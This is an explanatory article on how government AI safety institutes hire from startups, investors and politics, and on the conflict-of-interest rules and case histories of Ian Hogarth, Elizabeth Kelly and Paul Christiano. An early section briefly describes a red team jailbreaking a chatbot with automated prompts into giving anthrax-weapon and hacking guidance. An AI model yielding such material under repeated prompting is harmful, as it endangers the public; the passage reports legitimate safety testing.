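# How governments recruit from startups and politics into AI safety institutes, and the conflicts of interest that follow

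## Why governments hire outsiders to test AI, and what rules apply to them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to approve or ban them. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, and the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. Their staff try to find dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, before the public gets the model. Few people can do this work, and many of those who can have worked for the companies whose models are tested or own part of them. Governments have hired them anyway, and have sometimes put founders, investors or political advisers in charge. Governments use conflict-of-interest rules to try to keep these people's obligations to others from influencing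 their work.

### What the institutes do

The British institute, UK AISI, grew out of a 2023 taskforce and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described the work of its red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a lethal anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran their own algorithm, which sent the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After a test, the team sends its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

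Other tests measure what a model can do without many of the restrictions in its public version. UK AISI's researchers remove those restrictions and then give the model hard tasks, as Eastern Eye, a British weekly, explained in August 2026. The institute shares its findings with the developer but cannot order it to act on them or to hold the model back. The researchers also don't learn how the companies trained their models. They see unreleased models only because the main developers have agreed to provide access, under arrangements that The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes as voluntary.

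The American institute sits in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its access is voluntary too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the 2025 change and gave the centre the job of making agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same office therefore examines the companies' products and defends their interests abroad, which would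 give it reason to stay on good terms with them whoever ran it.

A company that gives testers access voluntarily can stop without breaking the law. In early September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Neither company answered when ITPro asked for confirmation. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in writing that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that the institute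 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and attributed the institute's access to "trusted relationships". In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

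Trust between an institute and a company is thus useful, though on this evidence it matters less than a request from the company's own government. But a tester who needs a company's goodwill to do any testing has a motive to be gentle with it. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that it has not been gentle. However, it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot compare what it found with what it published.

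### Skill, speed and access

In January 2024 UK AISI advertised for people to lead teams on cyber misuse and on loss of control, which includes the possibility that an AI system copies or improves itself without human restraint. The advertisement, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better than they did then. People do not learn to measure an AI system's ability to copy itself by working in a ministry. The intelligence services can supply some of the skill. Adam Beaumont, for example, the institute's interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. But experience of building the largest models is concentrated in the companies that build them.

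Outsiders don't always have technical expertise in AI. When Donald Trump returned to office, he appointed two venture capitalists, David Sacks as AI czar and Sriram Krishnan as senior AI policy adviser. The Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that their expertise was in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of models. Technical knowledge is a good reason to hire a research scientist but a weaker one to hire an investor, who has to be useful in other ways.

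One possible reason governments hire outsiders is speed. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she is kept awake by the pace of the technology relative to the institutions that have to respond to it. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, the institute released its findings six days later. Civil service recruitment, with its rules on open competition, takes longer than that, and ministers hope that people from startups will bring the habit of deciding quickly. That hope is reasonable, but the six-day turnaround doesn't prove it right, because the testers came from universities and intelligence agencies as well as companies.

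Governments also hire outsiders for their access to companies. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who has invested in or worked at such a company can call its leaders directly and knows which version of a model to ask for.

A political adviser offers a different kind of access, to ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment page for technical staff, promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and work with the prime minister's AI adviser. A warning about a model does little good if it never reaches ministers, and a director they already trust can get them to read it. Ministers also control funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget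 2026* (2026) reported that the British Budget of October 2026 allocated a further £120 million. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British figure. Some observers of the American centre think moving it closer to the president could win it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

Governments cannot match AI companies' pay. Most offers at UK AISI fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and the top figure already stretches the ordinary scale by adding a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base alone, or about £21,600 at the top level. The £145,000 limit does not apply to senior leaders. The New York Times converts that limit to about $195,000 and reports that many of the staff walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.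 It names no individual packages, so the gap can only be roughly estimated, but even a $2 million package would be about ten times the limit.

People accept the lower pay partly because they expect it to be temporary. Some at the institute call the job a government "tour of duty", meaning a few years of public work before returning to a career elsewhere. This expectation makes it possible to recruit people at £145,000, but it also means that many recruits will be testing models made by companies they are thinking of joining next.

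### Four ways in which interests collide

Someone who joins an institute while holding shares in an AI company can profit from the job. A bad test result may delay a product and lower the developer's value, while a good one may help the developer raise money. The head of an institute could benefit without falsifying anything, because they also influence which models the staff test first and when they publish. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs UK AISI, dealt with this conflict by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

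Testers who come from an AI company may feel loyal to it even if they own no shares in it. Its safety staff are their former colleagues, perhaps friends, and testers who spent years on the company's methods will be inclined to believe that those methods work. The likely harm is that they soften a finding by letting go of a doubt that a stranger would have pursued. They may also leak information. UK AISI handles unreleased models from rival developers, and a remark to an old colleague about a competitor's results could be valuable even if nobody meant it as a favour. But their history with the company is also the reason to hire them, because they know where its own tests were weak.

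A recruit from politics brings loyalty to a minister or a party, which creates a danger of political steering. A director might delay an awkward result until after a trade negotiation, or exaggerate a risk that suits the government's plans. Political steering can happen whoever the director is. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to industry. The AP gave no example of a changed finding, but CAISSI had by then stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little to check.

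An official who leaves for an AI company can do harm both before and after the move. Hoping for a job offer gives them a reason to treat the company leniently while they still work for the government. Once hired, they can use what they know about rival models' weaknesses, the government's testing methods and perhaps ministers' intentions. Because companies pay more, nearly everyone on a technical team has a reason to leave, including people who came from universities and had no financial stake in AI companies when they joined.

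Any of these can also damage public trust in the institute, even if nobody misbehaves. An institute without legal powers depends on people believing its reports. If readers suspect that the person who signed a favourable report stood to profit from it, the report loses most of its usefulness.

### What each safeguard can stop

Officials distinguish three kinds of conflict of interest. A conflict is actual when a private interest affects a public duty, potential when it could, and perceived when it could reasonably look as if it does. An official British procedure, *Non executive board member declaration of interests process*, uses these labels to assess each interest a board member declares, then records any measures agreed to manage it.

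Suppose a government asks Ruth, who founded a software company, to head its AI institute. She used to work for Halden, an AI developer, and holds £2 million of its shares. Halden's head of research is a close friend. She has a potential conflict of interest from the day she starts. It becomes an actual conflict when her shares affect how she handles the testing of Halden's new model. If she had quietly sold them the month before, she would still have a perceived conflict, because people would remember that she had owned them.

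Disclosure means putting the interest on record, often in a published register. If Ruth declares her shares, journalists can look for signs of favour and her deputies know when to speak up. But her incentive doesn't change, because she still owns £2 million of Halden.

Recusal means staying out of a discussion or decision. Ruth leaves the room when her staff discuss Halden's model, so she cannot rewrite that report. But a harsh report on Halden's competitor, Orrin, may raise Halden's value just as a favorable report on Halden would. Her staff also know what she owns, which could influence their work. Recusal works better for a minor interest than a central one. If the institute mostly tests five developers, a director who has to leave the room for every decision that might affect one of them will be absent from much of her job.

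Divestment means selling or giving up the holding. It is the only one of the four that ends Ruth's gain from Halden's share price, and it covers the reports on Orrin too. It does not address her friendship or the chance that Halden will offer her a job. It may also be expensive for her, since she forgoes any later rise in the share price. A government that insists on it will lose some candidates.

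A cooling-off period bars people from certain jobs or contacts for a time after they leave office. Suppose Ruth may not work for Halden for a year after she leaves. By the time she starts, what she knows about Orrin's unreleased model will be largely out of date, and Halden cannot hire her the week after a favourable report. But she can still favour Halden in the hope of an offer a year later, and she will still know what she learned about the government's methods. A longer ban reduces both problems but makes recruitment harder, because a tour of duty appeals only to people who can return to their careers afterwards.

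### The British code for board members

The main British rules for part-time chairs and outside board members are in the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019). The code covers non-executive board members of departments, agencies and other national public bodies, meaning people who sit on the board but don't run the organisation from day to day. Its publication page, the Cabinet Office's *Code of conduct for board members of public bodies* (2011), lists no update after 1 November 2019. The code was still in use in September 2026, when McDonald (2026), a science minister, cited it to explain how officials had assessed the job Matt Clifford, chair of a government research agency, was taking at Anthropic.

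Under the code, a new member must consider any conflicts when accepting the post and agree with the organisation how to manage them. Members must then ensure that no conflict arises "or could reasonably be perceived to arise". As a minimum, they must publicly declare any private interest of their own or their close family, financial or not, that may conflict or seem to conflict with the member's duties. The Cabinet Office's test for non-financial interests is whether a member of the public, acting reasonably, would think the interest might influence what the board member says or does. Ruth's friendship at Halden would probably have to go on the register.

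The recusal rules depend on the type of interest. A member with a financial interest in a matter must withdraw from both the discussion and the decision. A member with a non-financial interest must withdraw if it "might suggest a danger of bias", which leaves more to judgement. The code does not require members to sell shares, so the member and the department settle that between them. In practice, the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, may have to approve the arrangement.

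The code also bars members from using official information for personal gain or political purposes, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. They may not hold a paid party post or a particularly sensitive or high-profile role in a party, although sitting members of Parliament and some other elected politicians are exempt from the political restrictions. The code sets no common cooling-off period for later employment. Each body should have its own rules, which departing members must follow.

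Breaching the code violates the terms of appointment. It is not in itself a crime, though misusing information may break the law on confidentiality or insider dealing. A larger gap is that the code does not cover UK AISI's researchers, because they are not board members. Those the institute employs directly are civil servants and work under the Civil Service Code, while others may be on secondment (on loan from another employer).

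### The American criminal statute

US federal law makes it a crime for an official to take part in certain government business in which he or she knowingly has a financial interest (section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code). PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*, a copy of the law current to April 2026, lists the latest amendment in 2022. That amendment only updated references to other laws.

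The offence applies to officers and employees of the executive branch and certain other bodies, including "special Government employees", who serve temporarily or part-time. The official must participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter", such as a contract, an investigation or a request for a ruling. Giving advice or a recommendation is enough. The official must also know of the financial interest, which may belong to the official, a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, or an organisation in which the official serves as a director or employee.

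The statute also covers the financial interests of any person or organisation with whom the official "is negotiating or has any arrangement concerning prospective employment". If Ruth were an American official and had sold all her shares, she would still have to stand aside from Halden's business once she began discussing a job there.

Employees usually comply by recusing themselves. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the regulation that interprets the statute, requires an employee to stand aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. A test of a single company's model looks like a particular matter. It is less clear whether a voluntary, unclassified evaluation has a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances, and the answer may differ between a routine check and a report that could delay a launch.

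Officials can also get permission to take part in a matter despite having an interest in it. For an individual waiver, the employee first discloses the matter and the interest to the official responsible for the appointment, who must decide in writing and in advance that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. For special government employees on advisory committees, the appointing official can instead certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the conflict, which is close to the general argument for hiring outsiders to test AI. The Office of Government Ethics can also exempt whole classes of interest as too remote or too small to matter. Anyone may request a copy of an individual or advisory-committee waiver, although the agency can withhold what freedom-of-information law protects. Britain's register is more open in this respect,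 because people can find a conflict without already knowing that it exists.

Section 208 covers money and prospective jobs. It does not cover friendship, loyalty to a president, or gratitude to a former employer with whom the official has no remaining financial ties. It also does not cover an official who softens a report in the hope of a job offer but has not yet spoken to anyone about one.

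## An investor as chair: Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Rishi Sunak's government made Ian Hogarth, a technology founder and investor, chair of its AI taskforce in June 2023. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert service, and later Plural, a venture capital firm for experienced founders. Through Plural he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups, many of them in AI, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* He also had an engineering degree from Cambridge, followed by a master's that specialised in machine learning.

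From 2018 Hogarth co-wrote the annual *State of AI* report. Its 2022 edition cited a survey in which 69 per cent of machine-learning experts thought more AI safety was needed. The report also predicted that organisations working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would receive more than $100 million in 2023. Hogarth then wrote a Financial Times essay calling for the race to "God-like" AI to be slowed. When he took the government job, he owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies in that race.

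Ministers appointed Hogarth directly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024), which housed the taskforce, explains that ministers usually make direct appointments for short advisory jobs, such as leading a review or championing a subject. Hogarth's job was bigger, since he would run a taskforce with an initial £100 million and report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government announced these terms on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers wanted research on the risks of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, in time for a global summit that autumn. They modelled the body on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and promised its chair the same delegated authority, so that he could make decisions quickly.

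The taskforce's job was to promote the use of AI as well as its safety. In a September 2023 statement to the UK Parliament, ministers described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the industry's trade body, techUK, lists finding new uses for AI in the public sector as part of the job. A taskforce that helps decide which AI products the state uses can enrich the companies that sell them, so Hogarth's shareholdings would have been a problem even if his staff had never tested a model.

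The government cited Hogarth's "connections across the AI sector" as one of his qualifications. In the notes to the same announcement, it told journalists that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

### Recruiting the researchers

When Hogarth arrived, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to join. Hogarth posted an appeal on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers, with an online form for anyone who wanted to help.

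The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was by then called, published its first progress report on 7 September. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he reported had risen from three to more than 50 in 11 weeks. The recruits came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety research groups. Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, agreed to become research director and kept his university post.

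In its second report seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years. Jade Leung had come from OpenAI, where she led work on the governance of advanced AI. Hogarth wrote that his hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to work for the government. "We can't compete on compensation," he wrote, "but we can compete on mission."

Growth then slowed. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), listed 23 technical researchers and, as of January, a total of 168 years of experience. The target was 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to set up the research programme, was returning to his university. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, would work with the institute in some other way. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team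 at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director. The previous July, a potential recruit had told Hogarth's team that they might never get someone like Irving. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to *Our fourth progress report* (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

That is fast for a government department that started with one researcher. But Hogarth's measure is crude, because it counts what people did before they arrived and not what they found afterwards. It also rewards hiring from AI companies, where much of the experience is, so a higher score probably meant that more of his team were testing the work of former colleagues.

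By May 2024 the team had tested one frontier model before release. It had also published a finding that was unwelcome to the companies: even basic attempts could get around the safeguards in publicly available models.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Hogarth. Companies had already promised early access to their models when the government announced his appointment, so he can't take credit for that. His reputation probably mattered more for recruitment. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote that AI researchers there had been telling their contacts to join, and that some had used their goodwill with company leaders to help the taskforce. A career official would have struggled to get that kind of help. But Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", also depended on career officials. Ollie Ilott, who had run the domestic side of the prime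 minister's private office, became the taskforce's director and led its civil servants.

The early appointments also show how small the field was. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the taskforce's advisory board. One of the taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, a testing group at the research centre Christiano had co-founded. The group had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties did not depend on shareholdings, so an agreement about the chair's investments could not remove them.

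### What Hogarth agreed to

When Hogarth took the job, he negotiated conditions with DSIT's permanent secretary, which the department later published in his register of interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Most importantly, he could not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. The department identified four such investments: Anthropic; Conjecture, an AI safety start-up; Lakera, which sells software to protect AI systems from attack; and Stability AI, best known for an image generator. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera.

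These holdings could have influenced him in opposite directions. Anthropic stood to gain from good test results, but an alarming report about AI in general might help Conjecture and Lakera, because frightened customers and funders spend more on safety. People who worried that he would be soft on AI companies and people who worried that he would exaggerate the danger both had a reason to want him to sell the shares.

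He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had decided that it was out of scope. This was wise, because by the end of October 2023 Faculty was one of the taskforce's 11 partner organisations, and keeping the shares would have left him partly owning a company the taskforce worked with. The partnership casts some doubt on how the department decided which holdings were relevant to the taskforce's work. DSIT gives no date for the sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hogarth sold before the partnership began.

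Hogarth's shareholding in Stability AI was treated differently. The department reports only that he "has made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from it. It does not describe the arrangements or explain why he did not sell. Perhaps he could not find a buyer, or the company's rules made a transfer difficult. He might have promised any proceeds to a charity, which would remove his own profit but leave him some reason to want the shares to do well.

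Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving any company in which he had a financial interest. This matters mainly for the holdings he was allowed to keep, since those companies might later bid for contracts. The condition does not cover testing, where the department relied on the sales instead. The register lists "None declared" under procurements.

A confidentiality condition bars Hogarth from sharing non-public information from the job with his outside interests. The main one is Plural, where he remained a general partner, helping to run the firm. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to avoid any direct economic interest in such companies, except as a passive minority investor in a pooled fund. The wording is hard to follow, but it seems to allow a small indirect stake.

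No wording of the confidentiality condition could easily stop an investor from privately acting on what he learns. Suppose the institute's staff discover that an unreleased model can do most of what a certain kind of software company sells. A venture capitalist who knows this can avoid investing in such companies months before his competitors do, without telling anyone at his firm why. The code for board members forbids this, but nobody can check why an investor turned down a deal. There is no sign that Hogarth has used information this way. To rule it out, he would have had to leave Plural, and the government might then have lost him as chair.

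### Selling at the June 2023 price

Shares in a private company can take months to sell, because the seller has to find a buyer and may need the company's consent. Hogarth would already be chair during those months, and his decisions might affect the shares' value. DSIT and Hogarth therefore agreed that he would sell them at their value on the date he became chair, whatever the price at the time of sale.

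Suppose he held £100,000 of Anthropic shares that June. (The figure is invented, because DSIT has not published the real one.) Six months later he finds a buyer, and the shares are worth £150,000, perhaps partly because a successful government summit has made investors keener on developers with a reputation for safety. If he sold at the market price, he would make £50,000 from events during his time in office. Under the agreement, the buyer pays him £100,000 and gets the £50,000 gain. So from his first day he has no financial reason to delay the sale in the hope of a better price, or to help Anthropic in the meantime.

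The gains after the sale were much larger. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. At that valuation, the £100,000 holding would have grown to £22.5 million. This ignores dilution, which reduces existing shareholders' portion of a company when it issues new shares. If dilution had halved the holding's share of Anthropic, it would be worth £11.25 million.

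In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026) described the offering as the largest in history. Roberts's *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public* put the company's value over the first two days of trading at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. On the same assumptions, the £100,000 would have become between £37.5 million and £50 million for whoever bought the shares and kept them.

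The buyer's identity therefore matters. Someone who pays the June price for shares that have since risen gets a bargain. If the buyer were a friend or business partner of Hogarth's, he would have done them a favour and might still want Anthropic to prosper for their sake. Nothing suggests that this happened, but DSIT could have settled the matter by naming the buyer or confirming that the buyer had no connection to him.

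The Times estimated that selling cost Hogarth at least $10 million, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. Head Topics' *Ian Hogarth Loses $10 Million After Quitting Anthropic for Rishi Sunak Role* attributes the figure to Hogarth himself, but it wrongly implies that he had worked at Anthropic, so The Times is more likely the source. If the estimate uses the value in those first days of trading, a $10 million loss corresponds to only about $20,000 to $27,000 of shares at the $4 billion valuation, or somewhat more allowing for dilution. A holding that looks minor on appointment can therefore become a serious conflict within three years, which is a good argument for selling even small holdings.

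Hogarth told The New York Times that the sale was "expensive" but right, and that with a mortgage to pay he had not found it a trivial decision. In a podcast interview reported by HuffPost Greece, he argued that someone who helps to shape the rules for AI should not own shares in a big AI company. He did not think the British public would accept it, and he wouldn't either. His account is believable because he gave up a real chance of profit, although nobody knew in 2023 how large the profit would be. Sunak, who had asked him to take the job, later became an adviser to Anthropic.

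### What the public can check

The agreement was almost entirely private for its first 16 months. Hogarth started in June 2023, but DSIT's publication page for the register gives its first date as 18 October 2024. Until then the public had only a brief note in the announcement of his appointment, which named no companies. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, when there was no public register to show whether its chair still owned part of Anthropic. The register published later doesn't show whether he did at that point either, because it gives no sale dates.

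It also omits the sums, the buyers, and the names of an unknown number of companies in which Hogarth kept his shares. He declared these holdings to the permanent secretary, who judged them unrelated to the institute's work and attached no conditions. The same goes for several investments by his wife, who runs a carbon-removal company. Readers have to trust the department's judgement about which investments were relevant, and the case of Faculty is a reason to want to check it.

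The directorships are public, and two of them show how narrow the idea of scope is. Unitary uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks develops optical connections for AI data centres. The institute does not test either company's products, so the department can reasonably call them out of scope. But a general boom or slump in AI would affect both companies, and the institute's reports could contribute slightly to such a boom or slump.

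In the government's defence, the taskforce was subject to the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's permanent secretary was responsible for its spending, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament. Anyone leaving the taskforce would come under the standard rules on jobs after government. In June 2023 the government promised regular checks on Hogarth's interests as the taskforce's work changed, although DSIT has not published the result of any. Some investors would also refuse a public job if it meant publishing everything they own, which justifies keeping the sums private. It is a weaker reason for withholding the companies' names, since DSIT named, with no apparent harm to him, the five holdings that Hogarth sold or gave up any gain from.

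### Hogarth's position since December 2025

Hogarth's last term in the register ended on 9 December 2025, but he appears to have stayed on. The New York Times called him chair in May 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as "Our Chair" in June, and Head Topics gave him the same position in November. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published that September, did not mention him or announce a new chair.

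No newer register seems to exist. In January 2026 DSIT's page for the document still listed its last update as 24 February 2025, and in June the department's list of registers showed nothing more recent for him. By August the government had scrapped DSIT, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Hogarth is very probably still chair, but the government has not published the length of his current term or confirmed that the 2023 conditions still apply. DSIT's permanent secretary was responsible for enforcing those conditions, and that post disappeared with the department.

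## From the US institute's first leadership team: Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano

President Joe Biden's administration set up the American institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute's first leaders came mostly from government and universities, and none was a venture capitalist like Hogarth, but two still prompted questions about their loyalties. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had ties to AI companies and to a movement that worries about AI catastrophe. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House and later took a job at Anthropic, whose models her institute had arranged to test.

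### A complaint about research grants

The institute's first dispute about outsiders began before it had a director. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) summarised what the members wanted, which was for NIST to award research money transparently and hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federal grant recipients. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They also asked for a briefing on how the institute would spend its funds.

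A Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, explained what had worried them. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, said that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups. There was no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. A NIST spokesperson answered that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made", but would not say whether it had told the staff of such a plan.

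The letter did not name the two groups. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, told Politico that one of the groups was the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Senior RAND staff had also contributed extensively to the executive order under which Biden created the institute. If the sources were right, NIST was planning to pay an organisation that had helped design the programme, without making it compete for the money.

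The members had a good case in their complaint about procedure. With an open competition, other groups could have applied, and NIST would have had to explain why it preferred the winner. But the episode does not show that RAND's research was poor or that NIST wanted to do RAND a favour. NIST was short of staff and money and had a new job to do quickly. The anonymous policy professional may have had an interest too, since a technology company might prefer an institute that was less concerned about catastrophe. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director that October, told Politico that Congress was starting to realise "how much measurement matters".

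### The team of 2024

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Kelly as director in February 2024 and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly had advised Biden on economic policy. An administration official told TIME that she had also worked on the AI executive order from the beginning, so she knew the president's staff and what they wanted from the institute.

The Commerce Department announced five more leaders in April in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Two came straight from government. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, had managed internal operations at another Commerce agency, which had 300 staff. Mark Latonero, the head of international work, had been deputy director of the White House's national AI office. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, came from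 universities. Russell ran an AI division at the University of Southern California and had earlier spent more than a decade at government research agencies. Reich, a political scientist, took leave from Stanford to work with civil society groups.

Christiano was the only one of the five whose official biography included a job at a developer of frontier models. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit whose testing group had partnered with Hogarth's taskforce and later became METR.

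Christiano's new job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. Few people had as much relevant experience. But he would probably also test models from his old employer, and perhaps help decide whether the government adopted methods that his own groups had developed.

### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, before the department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. According to the article, the staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article relied on at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", one of whom alleged that officials had rushed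 Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone. Raimondo had reportedly chosen him herself.

Longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism, gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Many people in both movements worry that AI could destroy humanity, and critics think this concern distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Those critics could easily fault Christiano, who had put the chance that AI would end in doom at 50/50 on a podcast in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the estimate after his appointment.

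VentureBeat's article is weak evidence of a revolt. It did not say how many people had threatened to resign, or that its sources worked at NIST. Two unhappy employees would have been enough to make the story literally true. An April article reposted on NewsBlur called the report "controversial" and described the staff's opposition as a rumour. However, civil servants who object to a cabinet secretary's choice have good reason to stay anonymous, and a careful reporter might hide where they work. Some people at NIST probably did object, but outsiders can't tell how many.

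Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, was the only person VentureBeat quoted by name, and he had mixed feelings. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work in Biden's order, such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In a separate post he wrote that people should celebrate fast hiring, because the order's deadlines required it. But he also understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if leading scientists were going to quit.

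VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had no reply by publication. The department's April announcement did not address the objections either. In it, Raimondo described the new leaders as "the best in their fields", and Locascio, whose staff had supposedly threatened to leave, was "very pleased" to welcome them. We can learn little from this, since the head of an agency is unlikely to criticise the secretary's choice in a press release.

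Even if VentureBeat's account was accurate, the staff objected mainly to Christiano's beliefs, which is different from a conflict of interest. He would not earn anything from a finding that AI was dangerous. His beliefs could still have affected his work. He might have spent too much of a small budget on weapons tests and too little on discrimination, or treated an ambiguous result as alarming. But Biden had already ordered NIST to examine weapons risks, and Christiano's views were public, so his colleagues could check his results with them in mind. Emily Bender, a linguist who criticised the appointment under her own name, also objected to what it meant for NIST's mandate, not to a conflict of interest.

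### Christiano's seat on an Anthropic trust

Christiano had a more concrete tie that VentureBeat did not mention. When it published its article, he was still a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets its five trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority of them. The trustees must see that the company balances its shareholders' interests against its public purpose, and the company must notify them of certain actions that could significantly change its business. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who included Christiano and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny.

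Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so the position gave Christiano no financial reason to want its models to do well. But it gave him some power over the company and perhaps advance knowledge of its plans. If he had kept the seat, he would have been testing a company he was helping to govern, and its competitors could reasonably have objected.

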